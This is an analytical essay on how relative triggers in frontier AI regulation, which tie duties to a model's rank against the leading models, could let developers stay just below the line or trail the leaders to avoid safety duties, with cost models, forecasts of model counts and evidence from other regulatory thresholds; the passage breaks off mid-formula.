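# How developers can game AI rules that apply only to the leading models

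## What relative triggers are and where they are used

Frontier AI regulation covers the most capable general-purpose models, which can write software, answer questions in biology and carry out long tasks. It typically requires developers to publish a plan for managing severe risks, test their models for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents to a government office. That work takes money and staff time, and most AI models pose little of the danger that lawmakers have in mind. So every such law needs a trigger, which is the criterion that determines which models or developers its duties apply to.

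Many triggers consist of a single number. For example, a law may apply to every model whose training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it, exceeds 10^26. Such a number is a fixed floor that doesn't change regardless of what the best developers do next.

A relative trigger applies a rule to a model based on how it compares with the best current models. A developer can therefore fall outside the rule without changing its own model, because a rival has released a better one. A developer that wants to avoid the rule's duties has reason to consider where it stands in the field, and perhaps to stay a little behind the leaders. How far it can do this depends on the details of the trigger.

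### The steps of a relative trigger

A regulator that applies a relative trigger has to settle five things.

1. The measure. Training compute is one candidate. Another is a capability index, a single score that combines a model's results on many tests. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, favour compute as a first filter, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outside party, such as the company that rents out the chips, can verify it. They concede that capability tracks risk more closely. It is also much harder to measure, and nobody can measure it before the model exists.
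2. The models to compare. The pool may include every model in the world or only those on sale in the jurisdiction. It may or may not include models that a company uses internally and has never released.
3. The reference model. Usually this is the top scorer in the pool, and its developer is the leader.
4. The line, meaning the level at which duties begin. The regulator works it out from the reference model by some formula, such as "six points lower".
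5. The list of covered models, which are those at or above the line. Here the regulator must also decide whether to run the test once, when a developer releases a model, or to repeat it as the field moves.

A fixed floor needs only the measure, the line and the list. It involves no comparison, so a developer can work out its legal position without knowing anything about its rivals.

Relative triggers use a reference model to set the threshold in one of three ways. A ranking rule covers the top N models or developers, so the threshold is the score of whichever is in Nth place. A distance rule covers every model within a set margin of the leader. The margin can be a number of points on an index or a ratio, such as one tenth of the compute of the largest training run. A time window covers any model at least as good as the best model from a set number of months ago, such as 12.

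Suppose the leader's newest model scores 100 on a capability index, and the leader gains one point a month. The law uses a distance rule that sets the line 6 points below the leader, so the line is at 94 today, 95 next month and 106 in a year. A developer whose model scores 93 does not have to comply. A developer at 95 does, but if it leaves that model unchanged, the line passes it in a little over a month. A follower that improves as fast as the leader stays the same distance behind and keeps the same legal status.

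The example also has four followers, with scores of 97, 95, 93 and 85, who all improve at the leader's pace. Four different rules would cover the same three developers today but would later differ in which developers they cover.

| Rule | Today | After 12 months, everyone gaining 1 point a month | After 12 months, everyone gaining half a point a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed floor at 94 | line 94, 3 covered | line 94, 5 covered | line 94, 4 covered |
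| Within 6 points of the leader | line 94, 3 covered | line 106, 3 covered | line 100, 3 covered |
| Top three | line 95, 3 covered | line 107, 3 covered | line 101, 3 covered |
| At least as good as the leader six months ago | line 94, 3 covered | line 106, 3 covered | line 103, 2 covered |

The fixed floor covers more developers every year. The distance rule and the six-month window cover the same developers while the leader gains one point a month, because it then gains six points in six months. If the leader slows to half a point a month, its score from six months ago is only three points below its current one, so the window no longer covers a developer that stays six points behind. If progress stopped completely, the window would cover only developers level with the leader.

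### Relative definitions already in circulation

The most important legal example is in the European Union's AI Act, which puts heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These providers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure against theft. A model can fall into this class by having "high-impact capabilities". Under Article 3(64), a model has these if its recorded abilities are at least equal to those of "the most advanced" general-purpose models.

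The article gives no date, so the phrase could refer to the best models at one particular moment, such as the day the Act entered into force, or to the best models at any given time. Heim and Koessler argue that if the legislature had meant a particular moment, it would have named it, since companies need to know what the law requires of them. They conclude that the provision "arguably" refers to a changing set of models, those at or above the frontier at each point in time.

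This is an argument from silence, though a fairly good one. It is awkward for Article 51(2) of the Act, which sets a fixed threshold: a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, though the provider may contest this. If the underlying definition moves with the frontier, the European Commission has to keep moving the threshold too, as Heim and Koessler accept. The Commission can amend it in the light of new technology. Bigger training runs at the frontier are a reason to raise it, but more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

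Article 3(64) also leaves much of the five steps open. It does not specify the measure, and it refers to "the most advanced" models in the plural without specifying how many. Read literally, it sets a margin of zero, so a model that comes close to the best ones without matching them would fall outside the definition. A looser reading would include any model comparable to a handful of leading models. For now, the choice between these readings matters less than it might, because classification relies mostly on the compute threshold, which Heim and Koessler call the most concretely outlined route into the systemic-risk class. The Commission can also designate a model of equivalent capability or impact, based on criteria such as its number of users.

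Outside legislation, relative triggers usually use a one-year time window. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary performance benchmarks or tests for high-risk capabilities. Only widely deployed models count, so a model that a company keeps for internal use never raises the threshold. A model keeps its frontier status until a better one has been widely deployed for a full year.

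*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information should check the safety claims of leading AI companies. It counts a company as leading if it makes a general-purpose model or system that is "no more than a year" behind the best at the time, as judged by a broad set of capability benchmarks. The paper describes this definition as similar to the Forum's, with the main difference that it includes whole systems, meaning a model together with the software and tools around it. That difference matters to a developer trying to stay below the threshold, because better tools can make a modest model far more useful.

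Brundage and colleagues chose a capability-based window to make clear that the concern is what a system can do, but they do not present the twelve months as a finished legal test. They acknowledge "problems with relying on a single threshold, and with temporal thresholds generally". One such problem is the tightening in the table above, where very few systems remain in scope if benchmark scores stall and a great many do if scores rise quickly. Another is that a specialised model can be dangerous in one field, such as biology, and still score poorly on general benchmarks. They also suggest that legislators so often prefer compute, revenue or spending because these measures, though imperfect stand-ins for capability, are easier to administer and let a company predict where it will stand.

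### What US law uses in December 2026

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three state laws on frontier models as enacted: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California's law applies to foundation models (broadly trained models that developers can adapt to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how they compare with the best current model. Revenue matters only in determining which frontier developers are "large" and owe additional duties. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), late amendments raised the revenue figure for that group from $100 million to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and removed a power that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation.

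New York and Illinois follow the same pattern, and a federal draft largely does too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026. It finds that the draft's definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" largely align with those of the states. Unlike the state laws, the draft also applies a revenue test to ordinary frontier developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts in the same group because all of them centre on published safety frameworks.

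In Congress, the clearest text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records, and it went to committee. The bill sets a fixed floor of 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Above the floor, it defines two tiers by the developer's revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" frontier developer has revenues above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion. A "very large" one has revenues above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion.

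The bill lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise these thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official must review them at least every two years and decide whether an increase is warranted. The stated aim is to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account gains in algorithmic efficiency and other factors. This is an absolute standard, since a model's danger does not depend on its rank. Better algorithms make a given amount of compute more dangerous over time, which would be a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the official would have no power to do so. In practice, a threshold that can only rise may end up following the largest training runs, and would then behave somewhat like a relative trigger with a long delay.

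An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, also uses a compute threshold, again set at 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says every developer above the threshold would have to submit its systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The threshold could change only with the approval of Congress.

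Two newer proposals would impose stricter duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with a revised FRONTIER Act that Trahan now leads. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a House proposal from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, even internal, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

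The comparison by Hashim and colleagues covers what developers would have to do, but not the test for which developers would have to do it. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act don't give a test either. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, uses the term "frontier models" without defining it. The definition may matter a good deal, because a developer that has to publish a safety plan loses little by being covered, while one that needs permission to release its product or has to slow its research stands to lose much more.

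The White House has its own process. Shortly before the June draft, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the administration unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. By December, Hashim and colleagues described the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration was already doing. The Force had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If officials decide whom to approach by looking at who is ahead, this process is a relative trigger with no written threshold, and a developer just behind the leaders would have to guess whether it was next.

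The enacted state laws, and the bills in Congress whose tests are known, use fixed minimum thresholds, usually with an additional revenue or spending test. Relative triggers currently appear in the European definition, in the terms that industry and auditors use, and possibly in executive practice.

### Why anyone would want a relative trigger

The argument for relative triggers starts from the fact that the field outgrows fixed floors. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. When they wrote, in mid-2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations, the floor in a 2023 US executive order. They could name only a few models above the European figure of 10^25 and thought there might be a handful more. By April 2025, outside estimates put about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. The 2024 and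 2025 counts do not cover exactly the same models, but the numbers have clearly risen.

As computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve, smaller and poorer firms cross a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler warn that the requirements then become increasingly burdensome for the firms and costly for the regulator to oversee. Brundage and colleagues similarly worry that a startup that cannot afford even a light audit might give up on launching its product. A relative trigger stops covering such firms as the leaders move further ahead. It also keeps the regulator's attention on the newest models, which people understand least because they are new.

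This protects small firms only to the extent that they are behind. A small company with an unusually good model would be covered under any of the three forms, and a revenue test, of the kind American legislators favour, would protect it more directly. The larger objection is that a model does not become less dangerous when it leaves the scope of a relative trigger. Its capabilities are the same, and someone else's model can now do more. Heim and Koessler allow for this when they discuss where to set compute thresholds. They write that if society fails to keep pace with rising capabilities, there may be good reason to keep the threshold below the frontier and regulate more models.

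Researchers have tried to quantify how steady the numbers are. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed various compute thresholds up to 2028. They looked at both fixed thresholds and "frontier-connected" thresholds, which are distance rules based on compute that cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date.

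They used 296 models from 2017 to 2023, taken from a database of notable AI models kept by the research group Epoch AI. They left out 2024 because the database takes some months to catch up with new releases.

1. They project the total compute that the world will spend on AI. The historical data suggested growth of 6.3 times a year and a separate analysis suggested 3.4 times. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which yields about 4.1 times a year.
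2. They assign 40 per cent of that compute to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models and to experiments.
3. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes, using a pattern that held in every year of their data: models ten times as large receive, as a group, roughly ten times as much compute. In 2023, 90 per cent of all training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra.
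4. They make an assumption about how much of a year's training compute goes into the single largest run. In the past this share has varied a lot. GPT-3 took 46 per cent in 2020, and Google's Minerva took 15 per cent in 2022.

They then count the models above each threshold and repeat the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

A stripped-down version of the arithmetic shows why the two kinds of threshold behave so differently. Call the year's total training compute T and the largest run's share of it s, so that the largest model takes M = sT. Suppose the tenfold pattern holds exactly, so that models up to any size m together account for a fraction m/M of the compute. Dividing the compute spent at each size by the cost of one model of that size, and adding up, gives the number of models between two sizes a and b:

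number of models = ln(b/a) / s

For models within a factor of ten of the largest, b/a is 10, so the count is about 2.3/s and does not depend on the total T. If the largest run takes 15 per cent of the year's compute, there will be about 15 models in the band, even if the industry spends a thousand times as much. For a fixed floor F, the count is ln(M/F)/s. The largest run M grows about fourfold a year, so with the same 15 per cent share, each year's count is roughly nine models higher than the last.

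By the end of 2028, Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP (their 90 per cent interval), with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81. In their forecasts, the number of new models above both of these thresholds rises every year, while the median for the frontier-connected threshold stays at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

These figures are easy to misread because the fixed-floor forecasts are running totals, while the frontier-connected forecast is a number per year. Over four years, 14 to 16 models a year comes to about 60. That is far fewer than the 165 above the European threshold, but only modestly fewer than the 81 above the floor that American legislators use. The difference grows if the regulator repeats the test over time. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year, even a record-setting model would be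 more than a factor of ten behind after about 20 months, and its developer's duties would lapse, whereas under a fixed floor they would continue indefinitely.

"Steady" describes only the median, which has no upward trend. The 90 per cent interval for any one year runs from 6 to 35 models, which is uncomfortably wide for a regulator deciding how many evaluators to hire. Much of the uncertainty seems to come from the largest run's share, since many more models fall inside the band when the market has many developers near the top than when it has one dominant developer.

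Kumar and Manning list several reasons why their totals differ from the number of models a law would actually reach. The database holds only notable models, so the counts are probably too low, especially for models far below the frontier. Some models are never offered in Europe or the United States. Companies that modify someone else's model might acquire duties of their own. The rules might also discourage developers from releasing models that fall in scope. The forecast does not include that last effect because it extrapolates from past training patterns and assumes developers do not respond to the threshold. A company planning a training run one ninth the size of the largest could reduce it to one eleventh, and would then have no duties under the frontier-connected threshold.

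## When it pays a developer to stay just below the line

Whether a company would shrink a training run to escape a set of duties depends on what the duties would cost it and what the lost capability would have earned.

Suppose a developer's best model would score g points above the line on a capability index. That score is the developer's natural position. Each point brings in v dollars a year, through extra customers or higher prices, and the duties would cost K dollars a year. If the developer releases its best model, it earns its full income and pays K. If it releases a weaker model that scores just under the line, it pays nothing for the duties but loses v for each of the g points. Holding back therefore pays when

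v × g < K

Suppose a developer is two points above the line and would face duties costing $50 million a year. If each point is worth $20 million, holding back loses $40 million and saves $50 million, so the developer gains $10 million. If each point is worth $100 million, holding back would lose $200 million to save $50 million, so the developer releases its best model. The break-even value is $25 million a point.

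Dividing K by v gives the distance above the line within which a developer would rather hold back.

| Yearly cost of the duties | A point is worth $20 million | A point is worth $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | holds back within 0.25 points | within 0.05 points |
| $50 million | within 2.5 points | within 0.5 points |
| $500 million | within 25 points | within 5 points |

In the running example, the leader scores 100 and gains a point a month, and the line sits six points behind it, at 94. A developer with a natural position of 96 has to give up two points to stay below the line. A year from now it will still have to give up only two points, because the developer and the line rise at the same rate. By then it can sell a model that scores just under 106 with no duties attached, although the leader's model carried the full duties when it scored 100.

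This complicates an argument that Heim and Koessler make for compute thresholds. They consider such thresholds fairly hard to dodge, because a developer that trains with less compute generally gets a less capable model, which also poses less risk. That seems right at any one moment, and holding back may then do some good. But the developer has also skipped the tests and safeguards, so the net effect on risk depends on whether those would have reduced it more than the missing two points do. Under a relative trigger, the developer also only has to stay behind the leader, so it can build more capable models as the leader does.

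The formula also assumes that the developer knows where the line will be on release day. If the leader's next model is a point weaker than expected, the line will be a point lower too. A developer that aimed just below the expected line will then be covered by the rules despite having given up two points. A careful developer would therefore leave a buffer, but at $20 million a point, one extra point raises the total sacrifice to $60 million, which is more than the duties cost. In this example, the uncertainty alone is enough to make holding back not worthwhile.

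The leader would have to give up the most points to get below the line. Its nearest rival scores 97, so if the leader dropped out of first place, the line would move to 91. Getting below that would take a drop of more than nine points, which would cost the leader over $180 million even at the lower value. A distance rule therefore mostly tempts developers in the middle of the field.

### What the duties cost

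The $50 million is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado describes the burden on developers of relatively harmless models as a "compliance tax" of risk frameworks, audits and reports, but does not estimate its cost. She proposes a definition that moves with the frontier. This would relieve developers far behind the leaders of that burden, but give those near the line a reason to stay just below it.

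California's additional duties begin at $500 million in revenue. For a company of that size, $50 million is 10 per cent of revenue, and the break-even value of $25 million a point is 5 per cent. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the same sums are 1 per cent and half a per cent. The larger company therefore has no reason to hold back if one more point of capability raises its revenue by more than half a per cent.

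Duties to disclose probably cost much less than $50 million. If a developer already has a safety policy and tests its models, it mostly has to write up what it does and publish it. When a model crosses the European compute threshold, the provider's notification mainly gives an estimate of the training compute, to two significant figures, and explains how the provider calculated it. If such duties cost $5 million a year, a developer that earns $20 million for each point would hold back only if it were within a quarter of a point of the line, and few developers can control a training run that precisely. The other duties in Europe's systemic-risk class are heavier and last as long as the model is in use.

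Licensing changes the arithmetic because its main cost is time. Suppose approval takes d months while the field gains a point a month. The covered developer's product is then always d points weaker than it would have been, which costs v × d on top of K. Holding back now pays when

v × g < K + v × d, or equally when g < K/v + d

When duties cost only money, the developer will always release its best model if v is high enough. This isn't true if it needs a licence that takes three months to get. A developer two points above the line loses two points by holding back and three by applying, so it holds back however much a point is worth. It doesn't need to build a weaker model, because the line will pass its existing one in a little over two months, and it can then release that model without a licence.

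The delay costs less than v × d if the leaders have to wait for the same licence, because a covered developer then loses ground only to developers outside the scheme. A regulator could also fix a model's status on the day training ends. Developers could then no longer wait for the line to rise above a finished model, though they could still choose to train a weaker one. The difference between licensing and disclosure still matters for the bills now in Congress, because a relative trigger attached to the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme would create much stronger reasons to hold back than the same trigger attached to a transparency law.

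A developer can also ignore its duties and risk the penalty. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, European fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, 3 per cent is $150 million, so ignoring duties that cost $50 million would pay only if the chance of the full fine were below one in three. For a company a tenth of that size, the maximum fine is well under $50 million, so on money alone it would do better to break the law than to comply or keep its model below the line. However, the Commission can also demand changes to the model.

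### When one developer's escape covers another

Under a distance rule, a mid-field developer that drops below the line doesn't change any other developer's duties. A ranking rule always covers the same number of developers, so when one drops below the line, the next-ranked developer becomes subject to the duties.

Suppose the law covers the top three developers. The first two are far ahead. Developer A is third, with a natural position of 96, developer B is fourth with 95.5, and the fifth has 90. A point is worth $20 million to each developer and the duties cost $50 million, as before.

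1. A lowers its score to just under 95.5. This costs a little over $10 million and saves $50 million. B, which has changed nothing, is now third and has to comply.
2. B drops just below A, at very little cost, and A is covered again.
3. They keep undercutting each other until A reaches 93.5. By then A has given up 2.5 points, worth $50 million, and going any lower would cost it more than the duties. B started half a point lower, so it can still afford to slip underneath.
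4. A is now covered and can't profitably escape, so it has no reason to sell a weakened model and returns to 96. B no longer needs to hold back either and returns to 95.5. A can now gain by slipping under B, as it did at the start.

At every pair of scores, at least one of the two developers would rather change its own. Neither can escape the contest by dropping below the fifth developer, because that would cost B more than $110 million and A more than $120 million.

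If the two developers have to choose without seeing each other's decision, the only stable outcome is a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which both choose at random according to set odds. Each releases its full-strength model one time in five, and otherwise picks a score at random between 93.5 and 95.5. Neither can do better by changing its own odds while the other's stay the same. On average, A gives up 1.2 points and B gives up 0.8, so together they lose $40 million of income to settle which of them pays a $50 million bill. The loss comes from each having to guess the other's plans, which real companies would also have to do, even though they don't choose their releases at random.

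The outcome depends on which developer commits first. If A commits first and B can respond, A would need to drop to 93 to be safe. That would cost A $60 million, so it stays at 96 and accepts the duties. If B commits first, it drops to 93.5, which is just low enough that A won't follow and costs B $40 million.

If a point is worth $100 million, A has no reason to drop below B. Giving up the slightly more than half a point required would cost A slightly over $50 million, which is more than it would save by avoiding the duties. In general, the third and fourth developers have a reason to compete for fourth place only if the gap between them is smaller than K/v, the cost of the duties divided by the value of a point. A ranking rule is therefore most unstable when developers are close together around the last covered place and the duties are expensive.

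Under a distance rule with its line at 94, A and B would be 2 and 1.5 points above the line, and both would hold back. Only two developers would remain covered, compared with three under the ranking rule. The ranking rule creates a different problem for B, which may have to set up a whole compliance programme because of a decision A made.

### How firms behave near other regulatory lines

The clearest evidence that firms stay just below a line comes from France, where a set of labour laws applies only to firms with at least 50 employees. These firms must, among other things, set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, form a health and safety committee and report every employment contract to the authorities each month. It also costs them more to dismiss ten or more workers at once. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and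 Van Reenen, 2016) studied the effect using tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on manufacturers.

The number of firms normally falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as firm size increases. In France the curve has a bulge just below 50 employees and a dip just above, then resumes its old slope at a lower level. The paper uses the size of the bulge, the dip and the downward shift to work out how large a burden firms behave as if they faced. For firms with 50 or more employees, that burden is equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

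They also estimate that a firm that would employ 59 people under the duties would do equally well by staying at 49. At 59 employees, the duties cost about €13,863 a year. As a check, they used company accounts to calculate the extra profit from having 59 workers rather than 49, and got €13,521. The cost is K in the holding-back condition and the extra profit is v × g, and the two should match for an indifferent firm. The check depends on an assumed 15 per cent cost of capital.

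Firms just below the threshold are also more productive than is typical for their size, as we would expect if some of them would otherwise have grown. They are also more likely to stay the same size. About 12 per cent of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that number for two years running, compared with 4 per cent of firms with 47 and 2 per cent of firms with 52.

The size of the burden is less certain than its existence. The estimated tax ranges from 0.7 to 5.9 per cent, depending on how quickly returns are assumed to diminish as a firm grows. The discontinuity at 50 is also less clear in a second official dataset, and some firms may simply under-report their headcount. The French research institute IPP (2022) questions the large economic costs that several studies have derived from the spike at 49.

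Garicano and colleagues note that research in other countries, including India, Italy and Portugal, found that firms grew more slowly just below legal thresholds, but that the thresholds had relatively little effect on the overall distribution of firm sizes. They suggest that overlapping rules, uneven enforcement or poor data may be hiding a larger effect.

The French study supports the logic of the condition but is weak evidence of how many AI developers would act on it. A French employer can control its headcount almost to the person and knows that the threshold will still be 50 next year. A developer under a relative trigger can't control its position that precisely or know where the threshold will be. Ambition may also matter. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied how the same French rules affect patents and found that they reduced only incremental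 inventions. They suggest that a firm attempting something radical will "swing for the fence" because it doesn't want to end up only slightly above 50 employees. Likewise, a developer attempting a large jump in capability expects g to be large, in which case K matters little.

Japan's fuel-economy targets fall in steps as a car gets heavier, so a manufacturer can get an easier target by adding weight up to the next step. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2018) looked for bunching, meaning more cars at the steps than a smooth distribution would contain, and found that vehicle weights rose in response to the rule. In the 2014 version of the study, they estimate that the rule led manufacturers to make 10 per cent of Japanese vehicles heavier, by 110 kilograms on average. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which defeats the purpose of the rule, and are more dangerous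 to people outside them. The extra weight causes a loss of about $1 billion a year, by a rough calculation.

They simulated alternative policies, using cost estimates based on how manufacturers redesigned cars to qualify for a 2009 subsidy. If companies can't trade compliance credits with one another, weight-based targets still do better than a single flat target because they spread the cost of compliance more evenly. The added weight cancels only part of that gain.

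Carmakers could add weight cheaply, and few buyers object to a slightly heavier car. AI developers sell capability, so lowering it hurts them far more, and the Japanese figures probably overstate how much gaming a capability index would provoke. Training compute is more like vehicle weight. Maldonado points out that newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which doesn't count as training. A developer could therefore cut training compute and recover some of the lost capability elsewhere, which makes v smaller for each unit of compute it gives up.

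Medical device makers bear a cost for going first, which was not a factor in either of the studies above. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compares the first device in each new category with the first follow-on device, using American approvals from 1977 to 2007. The pioneers spent 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer in the approval process, which implies roughly 28 months against 21. By a rough calculation, a delay of that length adds at least 7 per cent to the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Small firms were also less likely to be pioneers, possibly because they find the delay harder to afford.

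The delay apparently arose because officials were still deciding what evidence to ask pioneers for. Approval times dropped markedly once the regulator published objective guidelines for a type of device, and the technology's novelty had little to do with the delay. Earlier research on drugs found an advantage for early movers, so regulation doesn't always penalize going first.

The study did not involve a relative trigger, and it measured the delay, not whether anyone held back because of it. But AI licensing could cause a similar delay. The first model with a worrying new ability would probably have to wait while evaluators worked out how to test it, whereas later models could be assessed with the existing tests. At a point a month, a 7.2-month delay is equivalent to 7.2 points, more than twice the leader's three-point lead over its nearest rival in the running example. The evidence from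 devices suggests that publishing the tests early would reduce the delay for the first model.

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, gives more direct evidence that approval costs change what companies build. He compared established types of device that American regulators had deregulated with types they had not. Deregulation increased the quantity and quality of new technologies, especially from smaller and less experienced firms, and severe adverse events did not rise. He infers that product standards and the threat of lawsuits had partly replaced the checks before sale. Regulators knew those device types well, unlike new frontier models.

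### Arguing that a model falls short

European law already gives developers a formal way to benefit from having a less advanced model. Under the European Commission's *Article 52* procedure, a provider whose model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission. With the notification, it may argue that its model should exceptionally be left out of the systemic-risk class, for example by showing that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones.

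The provider can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, along with details such as the number of parameters, the training data and the tools the model will use. The provider bears the burden of proof and must cast clear doubt on the presumption. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. That standard changes as new models come out, so a rival's release can strengthen the provider's case.

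A developer can leave the systemic-risk class by making its model weaker, but not by making it safer. In the Commission's view, a model with high-impact capabilities poses systemic risk however well the provider has protected it, and the safeguards count instead towards fulfilling the provider's duties. This is sensible, because otherwise a provider could escape the law by promising safeguards that the law would then no longer enforce.

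The route is less attractive than it looks, because the duties still apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the provider must notify it again when the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds. Success is also uncertain, and a developer that gives up capability worth $40 million to save $50 million needs a better than 80 per cent chance of success to come out ahead.

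The timing may also be awkward, because developers plan their compute in advance and so may have to notify before training is complete. Suppose a developer expects its model to score 103 in nine months, when the leader will be at 109. The planned model looks like one of the most advanced if it is compared with today's leader, which scores 100. Avoiding the rules this way seems to suit developers well behind the frontier, whose models cross the threshold only because training runs everywhere have grown. A developer near the front would need to hold back by a wide margin or present pessimistic forecasts.

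### A promise to delay that depends on being ahead

The other AI case is a voluntary policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company plans to manage catastrophic risks from its models. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing those risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February, added an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

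In the July text, version 3.4, one of these promises applies when Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. "Highly capable" roughly means that the model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost or helps to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The promise therefore depends on Anthropic being ahead, but also on the model reaching a high, fixed level of capability.

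A second commitment applies when every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety case. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall precautions, and will delay if it needs to. Neither commitment applies when a close competitor has weak precautions. Anthropic's stated reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company also acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Anthropic (2026) has since clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

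For a relative trigger, this commitment is unusually gentle on the leader, because the delay ends when the lead does and the leader can never lose more than its lead was worth. Anthropic would gain nothing by holding back beforehand to avoid the commitment, since it would then certainly lose an advantage it might otherwise have kept. A licence is harsher because the leader must keep waiting even after rivals have overtaken it. However, Anthropic judges its own position, and a company under commercial pressure could read ambiguous evidence about a rival as proof that its lead had gone.

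The policy also shows how expensive some duties are. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security that can resist very well-resourced attackers, but says it can't commit to following its recommendations unilaterally. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep promises that the company would not honour in practice. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks.

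### The commercial reward for leading

The main reason not to stay below the line is that a better model earns more, and developers' budgets suggest that it earns a lot more. The upper tier in the FRONTIER Act begins at $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months, or about $280 million a month. If a month's work adds one point, as in the running example, and the company wants its money back within three years, each point has to bring in more than $90 million a year. A developer two points above the line, with duties that cost $50 million, would break even at $25 million a point. The estimate is more than three times that, so this developer would release its best model. The estimate is only a rough guide to scale because it combines a real spending figure with an invented index.

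At the planning stage, the same budgets make holding back more attractive. A company that has already trained its best model has spent the money, and it loses the full v × g by withholding that model. A company that plans a weaker model from the start avoids some of the spending. It may also give up very little profit, if it would otherwise have raised capability until one more point cost nearly as much as it brought in. So if developers hold back, they are more likely to do it when they decide the size of a training run than when they have a finished model, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

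The value of a point probably also varies between developers. Customers with the hardest problems will pay extra for the best model available, and the leading company finds it easier to attract researchers and investors, so slipping from first place to second could do much more harm than slipping from fifth to sixth. A developer that competes mainly on price has less to lose from being two points weaker, and a line set a few points behind the leader is likely to fall among such developers.

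## How followers copy frontier capabilities without taking on duties

A developer well behind the leader can release the best model it can build, and a relative trigger won't apply as long as the developer never gets too close to the leader.

Suppose that, in the running example, one follower reaches each of the leader's levels eight months late and another reaches them four months late.

| | Today | Month 18 | Month 36 |
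|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 118 | 136 |
| Line | 94 | 112 | 130 |
| Follower 8 months behind | 92, exempt | 110, exempt | 128, exempt |
| Follower 4 months behind | 96, covered | 114, covered | 132, covered |

The follower with the eight-month lag is never covered, however capable its models become, and it gives up nothing to stay exempt. In month 18 it sells a model ten points better than the one for which the leader has full duties today, but the law has never required it to test or report on that model.

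If the leader gains r points a month and a follower lags by ℓ months, the follower is r × ℓ points behind. A distance rule with a margin of m points covers it only if

r × ℓ ≤ m

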